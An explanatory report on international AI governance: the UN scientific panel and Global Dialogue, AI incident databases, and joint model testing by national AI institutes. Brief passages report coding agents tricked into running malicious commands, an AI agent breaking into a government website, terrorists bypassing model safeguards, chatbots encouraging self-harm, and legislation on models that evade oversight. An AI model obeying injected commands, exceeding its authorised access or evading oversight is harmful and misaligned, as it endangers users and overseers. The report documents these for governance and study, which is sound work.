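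The Preliminary Report has 386 references, a mixture of journal articles, preprints, reports by international organisations, test data and AI companies' own documents. Tucker and colleagues found the panel inconsistent for warning that developers mostly test their own products and then relying on evidence from developers or people close to them. The criticism is partly right. The panel's account of AI's hacking abilities relies heavily on documents from Anthropic, the company that built the model in question, but its estimate of how fast AI agents are improving uses data from METR, an independent evaluator. The panel does not explain how much weight it gave to each kind of source.

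Outside experts will have a larger role later. The panel called its report a foundation for wider consultation, and its account of the drafting includes no external review comparable to the two rounds behind the Safety Report. The lack of such a review is probably the main drawback of working so fast.

The panel dealt with disagreement by looking for common ground. The report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. Ressa called the result "the minimum we all agree on" and said that the most contested findings had needed the most evidence and negotiation. This approach makes the report hard to dismiss as the work of one faction, but it also hides where the 40 members disagreed, even though the panel's job is to document disagreements as well as consensus. The report does include disagreements among outside researchers. Economists' forecasts, for instance,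 range from a productivity gain of less than 1% over ten years to a scenario of full automation in which output rises tenfold and real wages fall sharply. Tucker and colleagues asked the panel to publish its threshold for consensus, set out competing views and state how confident it is in each finding.

### What the panel found

The panel arranged its findings in seven domains. The table gives one finding from each.

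| Domain | Finding |
|---|---|
| AI science and trajectories | The length of some software tasks that leading AI agents can complete has doubled every four to seven months. |
| Science, health, education and agriculture | AI helped to screen over 600,000 people in India for diabetic eye disease. It worked because a care network could treat the patients it found. |
| Economy | AI raises productivity in well-defined tasks, but nobody can yet tell whether these gains will add up across a whole economy. |
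| Security, systems and environment | Attackers tricked widely used coding agents into running malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts. |
| Human rights, information and democracy | Additional training can make a model up to 51% more persuasive, and false claims persuade people as well as true ones do. |
| Culture, autonomy and child safety | People have turned images of an estimated 1.2 million children in 11 developing countries into sexualised deepfakes. |
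| Management and governance | Over 40 types of governance instrument exist, but few come with any measure of whether they work. |

A common theme across the domains is that the effects of AI depend on how people set it up. In an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in mathematics practice than those without AI, and students whose AI tutor gave guided hints did 127% better. On a later test of what they had learned, students who had relied on the ordinary chatbot underperformed, while the tutor's design reduced this harm.

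Besides the economic questions, the panel said it could not reach conclusions about AI's environmental harm, the supply chain, the real-world effect of governance instruments, or the risk that people outside governments could use AI to start a pandemic.

The bias of published research towards rich, English-language settings affects all of these. Economic studies concentrate on the United States and Europe, on large firms and on formal jobs, and the panel warned that policies based on them may not suit the places where two thirds of the world's workers live. AI developers serve only a small fraction of the more than 7,000 spoken languages well, although over 1,000 already have the social and digital foundations needed. Poor language support can cause dangerous errors. In Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous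 antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

A panel with members from Burkina Faso, Uganda and Cabo Verde is well placed to notice such gaps, but it is less able to fill them because its mandate is to summarise existing research. If nobody has studied how AI affects street traders in Kampala, for example, the panel can only report that no such research exists.

### From Geneva to New York

The panel reaches governments through the Global Dialogue, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, five days after the report came out. The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, chaired the session after six months of consultations and more than 1,500 written submissions, according to the United Nations (2026). The programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* scheduled an hour for the panel on the first morning, directly before the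 high-level government speeches.

Governments and other participants had come with different priorities. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reported that governments were the only group in the consultations to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Capacity-building means help with computing power, data, skills and institutions. China had already told the General Assembly in February that capacity-building should be a core issue for the panel. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, asked in Geneva for financing and measurable progress. The EU's representative wanted governments to start from independent, trustworthy scientific evidence and cautioned them against competing by lowering their standards. The United States sent a White House science adviser, who spoke about adoption,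 economic growth and liberty. Guterres urged governments to build a global system for governing AI.

The outcome was a Co-Chairs' Summary, which López and Tammsaar wrote and no government had to sign. Its main themes, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, were AI divides, capacity, human rights, children and international cooperation. The summary also includes the idea, also in the panel's earlier report, that countries need the capacity to shape AI as well as access to it. This is weak evidence of the panel's influence, because governments had made capacity their top priority before they read the report.

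Under resolution 79/325, the process then continues in three steps:

1. The panel presents its next annual report at the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.
2. The co-chairs of that session hold consultations in which governments try to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI.
3. The results feed into a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact during the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027. There, states may also decide whether the panel and the Global Dialogue continue.

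Governments don't have to agree on anything until the consultations, and they never have to respond to a particular finding. The panel could also outlast the Global Dialogue, the forum where it was meant to report, because the panel members' terms run until February 2029 but the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session.

Tanner and colleagues reported mixed views of the Geneva meeting among researchers and officials who discussed it later in July. Several thought the panel had widened the UN's conversation beyond capacity-building to include safety and security, and more than one saw the meeting as the first real chance for governments in the global South to shape AI governance. Others found the discussion abstract.

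### The 2024 plan to divide the work

A year before the resolution, a group of experts had argued that no single body could do all this. Their proposal, published by Pouget and colleagues in August 2024, came out of a workshop held that July by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. They based their reasoning on several trade-offs. Broad membership brings political support but slows the work. Covering more topics attracts more countries but leaves less room for depth. Peer-reviewed research is the most reliable source but omits the newest company data.

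They therefore proposed two reports. The UN would run a process lasting several years in which governments and scientists together wrote a broad assessment of risks and benefits, roughly as the IPCC does. A separate body would keep producing a yearly report on advanced AI, led by independent scientists. The two would coordinate through written agreements, joint events and shared experts, but neither would wait for the other.

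The outcome broadly matches the plan. Of the two reports, the UN's is broader, while the Safety Report remains independent and has narrowed its scope to emerging risks. Bengio's double role also fits, since Pouget and colleagues expected some scientists to contribute to both.

The UN's panel differs from the body Pouget and colleagues had in mind. It works on a yearly cycle, and governments neither comment on drafts nor approve the text. Pouget and colleagues had considered a similar model, the UN's scientific committee on radiation, whose members review the evidence without needing governments to approve their reports. They thought this model would work less well for AI, because radiation science is stable while AI involves economic and security interests. They also warned that a purely scientist-led process at the UN might dilute the material on AI risks and still fail to win the political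 support that the UN is good at providing.

The warning about dilution looks wrong so far. The Preliminary Report covers loss of control, deception and cyberattacks at length, and Tucker and colleagues complained that frontier AI and catastrophic risk had crowded out the everyday harms of existing systems. They noted that this emphasis matched the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members. The warning about political support is harder to judge after one meeting, though the American vote is not encouraging.

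Pouget and colleagues had also cautioned the UN against relying too much on the independent report. The panel cites the Safety Report for several of its central claims, including the "evidence dilemma". Participants in the July discussion saw growing agreement about AI risks and credited it partly to the two reports. Since one cites the other and Bengio leads both, their agreement should be treated as weaker evidence than agreement between two separate teams.

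### The case for a universal panel, and the case against

Supporters mainly appeal to legitimacy. Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, accept that the OECD or the G7 group of rich democracies can move faster on technical standards, but argue that only the UN can bring every government together with companies and civil society to discuss sovereignty, fairness and safety. Attendance in Geneva supports this argument. CADE counted delegations from 163 countries, and the EU's diplomatic service counted more than 170. Even on the lower figure, most of the 118 countries outside earlier AI governance talks must have attended.

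One reply is that being present at the discussions does little for governments that had no hand in the report. Negotiators from developing countries wanted a hand in it and did not get one. Ressa answers that a report without recommendations is "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila". However, the panel has not avoided recommendations entirely. It mildly recommended a platform based at the UN, its own parent organisation, calling it a "promising option" for regular talks between AI developers, governments and scientists.

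The panel has so far avoided the slowness that critics usually complain about in UN bodies, and its planned briefs on subjects such as child safety and the environment should help it keep up. Oweke worries more that it may be moving too fast. The panel meets mostly online and publishes every year, so it has much less time for thorough review than the UN-backed biodiversity panel, which takes about three years over a cycle, or the IPCC, which takes even longer.

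The objection that the selection was political is stronger. A UN official chose the candidates, governments voted on the list as a whole, and nationality was a factor. But the panel needs some nationality rule to represent more than the few countries that build AI. The chair of the Safety Report picks colleagues, and outsiders cannot easily check those choices either. Publishing the reasons for the selection would answer the American complaint better than abolishing the quotas would.

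Funding is a related weakness. The General Assembly told Guterres to support the panel from existing resources, so it relies on donations. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund with money from the technology industry, paid for the first report. The UN has not published the amounts or conditions. Tucker and colleagues want donors to pay into a common pool, so that no government funds a particular piece of work. Fudan University's analysts were less concerned, arguing that rich countries have a greater duty to pay, provided that poorer ones gain capacity and a share in ownership.

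The objection that the UN panel duplicates the Safety Report has grown since 2024, because the two turned out to be so similar. Like the Safety Report, the panel's report is a yearly summary by independent scientists, without recommendations, under the same chair. The overlap has some value as a backup. If Britain stopped hosting the Safety Report, the UN panel could carry on much of its work, and if member states let the panel lapse in 2027, the Safety Report would still exist. But both take up the time of a small group of specialists, and the UN panel adds most on bias, privacy and environmental damage, which the Safety Report no longer covers.

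## The AI Incident Database and the OECD incident monitor

The two scientific assessments summarise published research, while incident records can show a new kind of harm before anyone has studied it. The two best-known public records are the AI Incident Database, run by a small non-profit, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. People submit and edit the database's entries, while software selects the monitor's entries from the news. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, counted 1,460 incidents in the database and 14,530 incidents and hazards in the monitor. They thought both draw on largely the same news sources, so most of the tenfold gap probably comes from their different methods.

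### How people build the database

Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database in late 2018. The aviation and nuclear power industries had long recorded their failures so they could learn from them, but AI companies had no shared record of theirs. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) recalled that AI companies kept making the same mistakes as a result. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and civil society groups, helped at first. McGregor and others then founded the Responsible AI Collaborative, which still runs the database and asks the public for donations.

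An entry starts when someone submits a source, usually a news article but sometimes a court filing, an academic paper or a social media post. An editor decides whether the source describes a new incident, which gets its own number, or one already on file. According to *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), the numbering imitates two American systems: Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the standard list of known security holes in software, and the National Transportation Safety Board's database of aviation accidents. The editors don't need proof of harm, because their guide defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" that involves an AI system and affects people, property or the environment.

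Anyone can submit reports to the AI Incident Database, but 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions by spring 2026, an average of about 40 each. Anonymous contributors had sent the rest. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found that a single prolific person often submits many of the reports on one incident. The number of reports on file is therefore a poor measure of how much attention an event received.

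The AI Incident Database accepts reports in several languages, and some contributors look for foreign cases with keyword alerts, language models and Google Translate. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) listed 109 new incident IDs for February to April 2026. Much of the work in those months went into finding older incidents that the database had missed, especially in non-English media, so the count doesn't show how many incidents happened in that period.

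Researchers then classify the entries. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) describes two of the schemes. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, created one with 70 criteria for the harm, the people and organisations involved, and the setting. The other has 18 criteria covering the AI system's goal, its technology and the cause of the failure. Classifying by hand is slow, so MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built a tool that uses a language model to classify entries. TIME described this work and reported that cases of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025, while malicious uses such as scams had grown eightfold since 2022.

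Anyone can download the whole AI Incident Database, which makes it easy to use in research. The OECD monitor limits each download to 100 results, so Mengesha and colleagues had to combine several downloads to study a single kind of harm.

### How software builds the OECD monitor

The OECD formed an expert group on AI incidents in January 2023, and the group's work led to the monitor. Its co-chairs came from the European Commission, two American government bodies and the Jožef Stefan Institute, a public research institute in Slovenia. McGregor also contributed, and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a charity, supported the monitor.

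The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* sets out the procedure, which dates from November 2024 and runs every day:

1. Event Registry, a news intelligence platform, processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event".
2. The monitor retrieves the events tagged with AI concepts such as facial recognition or self-driving cars. There are about 1,000 a day.
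3. A small language model reads the event summaries and discards those that seem unrelated to incidents or hazards. A larger model labels the remaining events as incidents, hazards or unrelated.
4. The models repeat the exercise on the individual articles, and the most common label wins. If an "incident" has three articles and two of them describe a hazard, it becomes a hazard.
5. Another model writes a title and summary and fills in details such as the country, the type of harm and the people affected. It uses three articles from different, highly ranked outlets.
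6. The software looks for similar records already in the monitor, and a model decides whether the new event belongs with one of them.

For the last step, the software turns each summary into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then compares two summaries, a and b, by their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The value is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts have little in common. The model that decides whether to merge receives only the ten closest matches.

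The monitor collects articles for up to four days after an event. The OECD chose this window to capture the peak of media coverage, and it warns that the monitor is likely to record later articles as a separate event.

The methodology page gives two rates for the monitor's output, around 10 incidents or hazards a day and an average of 30. The higher rate fits recent growth. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 18,935 records around 10 November 2026 and about 19,672 in early December, a gain of roughly 28 a day.

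Nobody at the OECD independently verifies the articles. The models also make mistakes, some of which readers can catch because the monitor publishes a reason for each label. One record from November 2026 concerned a police warning about AI-assisted hacking in Hyderabad. According to its summary, the attacks had resulted in significant financial fraud, but the monitor labelled the event a hazard on the grounds that no harm had occurred.

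### Definitions and the common form

The OECD published its definitions in May 2024. For an event to count as an AI incident, an AI system must have caused, directly or indirectly, at least one of four kinds of harm:

- injury or harm to people's health;
- disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
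- damage to property, communities or the environment.

For a hazard, it is enough that one of these harms could plausibly follow.

The OECD monitor defines hazards broadly, as events that could plausibly lead to harm. In November 2026 they included Norway's restrictions on new data centres, a German official's forecast that AI could eliminate 800,000 jobs over 15 years, and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese components. These are policy news more than near misses, and the AI Incident Database's editors, who look for discrete incidents, would probably reject them. Hazards made up 5,312 of the 14,530 records that Mengesha and colleagues counted, so anyone who uses the monitor's total as a measure of harm should remove them first.

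The expert group also helped develop a common reporting framework, published in February 2025, essentially a form that any country could use. Perset and colleagues collected 88 possible criteria from the database, the monitor, an OECD scheme for classifying AI systems and an OECD portal on product recalls. They kept the 10 criteria that appeared in at least three of these sources and added 19 others to fill gaps. Seven of the resulting 29 criteria are required.

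The table shows the required fields filled in for a real fraud described in the OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI*. Fraudsters used deepfakes, which are realistic fake images and videos made with AI, to convince a woman that she was in contact with the actor Brad Pitt.

| Required field | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Title | Fraudsters impersonate Brad Pitt with deepfakes |
| Description | A woman sent 830,000 euros to people posing as the actor |
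| How the AI system relates to the incident | Intentional misuse |
| Information about the submitter | Role, affiliation and relation to the incident, for example "affected stakeholder" |
| Supporting material | News articles or copies of the fake images |
| Severity | Incident or serious incident |
| Type of harm | Economic and psychological |

The date, the country, the name of the AI system and the organisation behind it are all optional. The OECD's account of the fraud does not name the tool, so a report based on it would leave that field empty. A report could meet every requirement and still omit the facts a foreign regulator would most want to know. The short list of mandatory fields makes reporting easier for victims and other outsiders, who often don't know these details. Perset and colleagues expected some authorities to make more fields mandatory.

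The OECD planned to test the form by letting outsiders submit reports to the monitor. Its methodology page still describes that submission process as under development.

### One event in two records

The two systems would probably treat later news about the Brad Pitt fraud differently. If police arrested a suspect six months after the first reports, an editor of the database could add an article about the arrest to the existing incident. The monitor could easily record the arrest as a second incident, because the article would fall outside its four-day window.

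The monitor seems to have handled an actual security breach in a similar way. An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian health department's website in June 2026. In November the prime minister announced a new AI regulator in response, and the monitor filed the announcement as an incident dated 10 November.

Mengesha and colleagues compared the two records on a larger scale by searching both for cases in which a chatbot had encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm by users in the United States. The database had 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, while the monitor had 8 and 77. But many of the monitor's matches were duplicates or general stories about how chatbots respond to suicidal users. Without them, the monitor had 1 individual case for 2024 and 3 for 2025, compared with 2 and 6 in the database. The database's other entries for 2025 were safety tests and reports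 that covered many users at once.

The searches were not identical, because Mengesha and colleagues had to filter the monitor's records before downloading them. Still, the monitor had six times as many matches for 2025 as the database but half as many individual cases. On this evidence, the monitor is better for following daily media coverage and the database for studying particular cases.

### Why a rising count does not show rising danger

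By the OECD's figures, reported incidents rose from 92 a month in 2022 to 324 a month in 2025, about 3.5 times as many. The Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* gives a similar monthly average of about 330. Over the same period the media also wrote much more about AI. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a conference talk by the monitor's developers, concluded that incidents had stayed stable as a share of all AI-related events in the news. The arithmetic is simple:

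incidents = AI events in the news × share that are incidents

If the share stayed constant while incidents grew 3.5-fold, AI events must also have grown about 3.5-fold. According to the monitor's website, the share has even fallen.

A stable share is not evidence that AI is safe, because it compares one kind of news with another. A wave of product launches could push the share down in a month when more people came to harm. Some of the trend could also come from a change in method. The monitor used older machine-learning techniques until November 2024, and the OECD has been relabelling the earlier records.

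The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the monitor's records into 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks, and tracks each theme's share of the coverage. These shares can mislead, because a theme's share can fall while its number of incidents rises if the other themes grow faster.

Mengesha and colleagues argue that a raw count mixes three quantities:

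recorded incidents = exposure × harm per exposure × chance that a harm gets recorded

Exposure is the number of opportunities for harm, such as conversations with a chatbot. Only the rate of incidents relative to exposure shows whether AI is becoming more dangerous to use. Interviews with 42 people who work on AI risk revealed a consistent need to know which harms were increasing, and a count of incidents alone cannot show this.

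Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate the quantities for chatbots and self-harm. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and had published data on how often its models gave undesired answers. The researchers applied these rates to all American chatbot users.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
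| Those in which the chatbot responded badly | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Bad responses as a share of such conversations | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |
| Matching entries in the database | 2 | 12 | × 6 |
| Matching entries in the monitor | 8 | 77 | × 9.6 |

By these estimates, total harm less than doubled and harm per conversation fell, though a reader who saw only the incident records would conclude that the problem had grown six to ten times worse. Much of the remaining growth in the records probably came from lawsuits and press attention after the first widely reported deaths.

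The estimates are rough. Mengesha and colleagues assumed that every chatbot behaves like ChatGPT, but companion apps that tend to agree with their users are popular with teenagers and could be worse. The most important figures also come from OpenAI, which has an interest in the answer. When the researchers allowed for uncertainty, their model gave a 59% probability that exposure was rising while harm per conversation fell, and a 10% probability that both were rising. The remaining 32% or so was "unclassifiable". They could not classify cyberattacks or deepfake scams at all, because attackers do not publish how often they try.

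The database's yearly totals need the same caution. The security blog RockCyber, citing Stanford University's 2026 AI Index report, says they rose from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025. The blog also mentions an analysis that traced a dip in 2022 to a limit on collection rather than a real fall in incidents.

### What the news misses

A harm must pass six filters to appear in the AI Incident Database or the OECD monitor. Somebody must detect it, recognise that AI was involved, keep a record and make it public. The database or monitor must then pick up the report, and the event must fit its definition. If half of the remaining cases passed each filter, fewer than 2% would appear.

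The filters also favour some harms over others. Mengesha and colleagues contrast a fatal self-driving car crash, which regulators investigate and reporters cover, with a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. People harmed by the credit-scoring model may never learn that a model was involved, and a company could replace it years later without anyone having identified the pattern.

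Reliance on English-language sources is a large part of the problem. *From Incidents to Insights* found that the database's sources were almost exclusively in English. According to the OECD's *Event Registry data*, the 150,000 articles behind the monitor are also in English. The monitor still includes events in non-English-speaking countries, and its records for a single day in November 2026 included cases from Serbia, Türkiye, Bulgaria and South Korea. But a local scandal is much less likely to be included if the English-language press never covers it.

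Newspapers in different countries also cover different AI risks. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared coverage in six countries, including India and Israel, but used only articles in English, so it left out Hindi and Hebrew newspapers. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warned that incident databases also overrepresent large, English-speaking organisations.

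Africa has more than 1.5 billion people, nearly a fifth of the world's population. But Iradukunda (2026), in *Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety*, found that African countries accounted for only about 1.3% of incidents in the OECD monitor and 4.2% of those in the AI Incident Database between February 2020 and July 2026. The database may have a higher share because its editors deliberately search African news sources and fact-checking services. Most of its African cases are scams, deepfakes and similar harms, which are easier to spot than a faulty model inside a bank or ministry.

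Lower use of AI could explain part of the difference, but Iradukunda puts more weight on weak monitoring. She also argues that other regions lose information when African cases go unrecorded. In July 2026, for example, a report described how the terrorist group Boko Haram had bypassed the safeguards of widely available AI models to plan attacks and troubleshoot weapons. Groups elsewhere can use the same models. Iradukunda wants support for local researchers and journalists, who are best placed to notice such cases, and channels for governments to share them.

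### Why companies and governments keep their own records

McGregor hoped that companies and governments would build their own databases alongside his and share the contents. The word "Collaborative" in his organisation's name refers to that plan. In June 2026 he wrote that this federation of databases "has not materialized in the way we hoped".

McGregor blames legal liability for the companies' reluctance. In American lawsuits, each side can demand relevant internal documents from the other through discovery. An engineer's honest account of how a product hurt someone would be very useful to the injured person's lawyers. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while about 2,000 similar suits awaited the outcome. He also points to a settlement by the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's suicide and to the growing number of suits against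 OpenAI. Many companies do collect bug reports and user complaints, which serve some of the same purposes without using the words "harm" or "incident".

This explanation is plausible, but McGregor does not measure how much the fear of lawsuits reduces sharing. Companies might keep quiet anyway to protect their reputation or trade secrets. Public filings don't settle the matter. *Whose Risks Count?* compared incidents with the risks companies had disclosed to the US securities regulator. When a filing left out the relevant risk, the researchers could not tell whether the incident had cost the company nothing or the company had not disclosed the cost.

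Governments already collect data on plane crashes, side effects of medicines and dangerous consumer products, but McGregor thinks politics makes it harder for them to do the same for AI incidents. When a government distributes information about security holes in software, companies and the public both benefit, and few people object. Data on harm, however, can expose powerful companies to lawsuits. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission had to fight for the authority to publish such data about ordinary products, and opponents still contest that authority.

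He therefore advises governments to start with AI security incidents, clearly label the data as security incidents, and add other kinds of harm once they have the staff and experience. He advises companies to have their own lawyers turn incident reports into engineering requirements, so that the lessons reach the people who build the product without creating new evidence for a lawsuit.

### Security first, or the aviation model?

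Starting with security is practical because officials and engineers already know how to report vulnerabilities to one another. The Australian case also suggests that governments respond quickly to security failures. Less than six months after the breach, the prime minister promised a regulator that would require rapid incident reporting.

However, many of the harms in the two records are not security incidents. A security register would leave out most conversations in which a chatbot encourages self-harm. It would probably also leave out a case the OECD mentions, in which a man spent ten days in jail because of a false facial recognition match. McGregor accepts that the broader collection would have to come later, but nothing guarantees that it would. He and Kathrin Grosse have also warned, in work for the OECD, that security methods are poorly suited to other kinds of incident. A government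 that built its system around security might therefore have to rebuild much of it to cover discrimination or psychological harm.

In the United States, pilots and air traffic controllers can report mistakes in confidence to a system that the space agency NASA runs. NASA removes identifying details before it shares the reports, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. After major accidents, the National Transportation Safety Board publishes its conclusions, but the law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. McGregor admires this "blameless" culture, in which the first failure is a chance to learn, and wants the AI field to develop one too.

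The aviation model addresses the liability problem more directly than starting with security does, but it would be hard to copy. The waiver protects individual pilots from their regulator, whereas AI companies mostly fear private lawsuits, so a confidential system for them would need a law that stops plaintiffs from obtaining the reports. Such a law could take evidence away from injured people, who often have no other way to learn what happened inside a model. Congress could limit this harm by protecting only the report and leaving the original logs and test results open to discovery. Anonymity would also be weaker, because thousands of pilots could have filed a given aviation report, but only a few companies run a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

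MITRE, an American non-profit, runs a site where companies can confidentially report attacks on AI systems, such as tampering with a model or feeding it malicious data. Attacks are probably the easiest kind of incident to start with, because the company is usually the victim and has less to fear from admitting what happened. For the same reason, the site is a poor test of whether companies would report harm that their own products caused to others.

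### From records to standards and laws

The OECD reaches governments through its committees. Its working party on AI governance, where member states' officials meet, discussed the reporting framework in June 2024. The Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that works through the OECD, discussed it that November and approved it on 13 December. Officials from several countries, including the United States, India, Japan and Brazil, contributed comments. Governments helped shape the framework before it was published, which should make them more willing to use it, but approval does not oblige them to.

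Technical standards are a second route. McGregor reports that the framework, which borrowed from his database, prompted work on incident standards at ETSI, a European telecommunications standards body, and at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). If those bodies finish the work, companies in many countries could record incidents in compatible ways even where no law requires it.

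The laws that do require reporting are narrow. Under the EU's AI Act, providers and deployers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to national authorities. Providers of the general-purpose models with the greatest potential for harm must report to the EU's AI Office, which the EU panel advises. Mengesha and colleagues point out that no one is required to combine the two sets of reports or publish them. They also think the definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would call serious.

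California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply only to a handful of frontier developers. Their reporting rules cover catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control, and neither law requires the reports to be made public. California gives developers 15 days to report, and New York will give them 72 hours from January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). These laws will probably add few cases to the public record. Researchers in Nairobi, and perhaps regulators there, may not learn about a dangerous failure reported to a regulator in Sacramento or Brussels.

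The US Congress has considered a voluntary approach. Representative Deborah Ross of North Carolina and two co-sponsors introduced the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (H.R. 9333) on 18 June 2026. The bill would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency, to set up a programme for reporting flaws in AI systems. The revised text, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026), calls for a national database of these flaws, which NIST could run itself or hand to a university or research institution.

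The bill defines a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of a safety or security policy, whether or not anyone came to harm. This would partly solve McGregor's problem, because a company could report a flaw without admitting an injury. For incidents, the bill would only have NIST convene interested groups to define security and safety incidents separately and assess whether voluntary tracking would be useful and worth the cost. NIST would have three years to report back to Congress.

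The House Science Committee approved the flaw-tracking measure and several other AI bills on 25 June 2026 (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The measure appears to have stalled since then. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* on 17 September that none of the AI bills that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor.

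Other members of Congress want mandatory reporting. Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas proposed that AI companies notify the Commerce Department within seven days of discovering certain dangerous incidents, such as a model trying to evade human oversight, according to PYMNTS, a business news site. The department would have to tell Congress about the most serious threats within 48 hours. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from July, would set national rules on incident reporting and independent audits for frontier developers and avoid differing state laws. Any of these bills that Congress has not passed when the current session ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and supporters would have to reintroduce them.

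## Joint model tests by national AI institutes

AI institutes test models to try to find dangerous behaviour before it causes harm, whereas incident records show harm after it has happened. Since November 2024, ten governments have compared their testing methods through the Network. Its members are technical bodies of governments, not universities, and they do not review the literature. The Network still counts as a research collaboration because its members run the same tests in different countries and share their methods and some of their results.

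### Ten members and their research partners

Ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024: the AI institutes, or offices with a similar job, of Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, India and the countries of Latin America are not members. The Network's *Mission statement* (2024) describes the members as "technical organisations" and sets out plans to cooperate on research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of other countries. It commits them to very little, because each of the four plans contains the words "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", including the plan to share results from domestic tests.

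Universities and public research bodies contribute to the joint tests. For the second joint exercise, Australia used researchers from Data61, part of the national science agency CSIRO. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, also lists the AI Institute at the University of New South Wales, the non-profit Gradient Institute and two security and AI firms. Academic researchers wrote many of the benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, that the Network has used.

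Test results reach policymakers through few intermediaries, since the people who run the tests already work for their governments. The Network also timed its first two exercises so it could present them at its own launch and at the Paris AI summit.

### November 2024: three institutes test one model

The first exercise, in October and November 2024, was a small trial to find out whether three competent teams would get the same result from the same model. The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on three public benchmarks: a set of school mathematics problems, a reading comprehension test that included questions with no answer, and a test covering 14 languages. None of the benchmarks measured dangerous capabilities, and the institutes knew that at least two were probably too easy.

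On the mathematics problems, Singapore's team at first measured an accuracy of 89.9%, while the American team measured 96.4%. All three teams had given the model eight worked examples with step-by-step reasoning, so their methods seemed similar. The teams then exchanged code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text and in how long they let the model reason. After the corrections, Singapore's figure was 96.2% and Britain's was 94.8%, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

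The reading test produced a gap that no debugging could close. The teams scored it with the F1 measure, which combines precision (the share of the model's answers that is right) and recall (the share of the right answer that the model found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The American team got a score of 82.7, Singapore's 77.5 and Britain's 73.3. The American team had spent extra time refining its instructions and had let the model reason before it answered, while the other two gave it basic instructions. All three approaches are legitimate. Basic instructions may be the better choice for estimating how an ordinary user will fare. But testing whether a model could help someone do serious harm requires looking for its best performance, and a score nearly ten points too low could have damaging consequences.

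Only the American institute ran the language test. The model did best in English and far worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili, but the worked examples were all in English, which may have widened the gap. The members concluded that they needed native speakers.

### February 2025: ten languages

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, which the Network presented in Paris. Members translated questions from three benchmarks into languages that included Farsi, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. This produced 6,000 new prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Singapore used them to test two open-weight models, Mistral Large from the French company Mistral and Gemma 2 from Google. Another AI model graded the answers, and speakers of each language then checked the grades.

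The automated grades looked fairly similar across languages, but human reviewers found errors in them, especially in languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. A government that had only the automated grades could have wrongly concluded that the safeguards worked about equally well in every language. The human grades were imperfect too, because reviewers sometimes disagreed about what counted as a safe answer, even within a single language and with a detailed guide.

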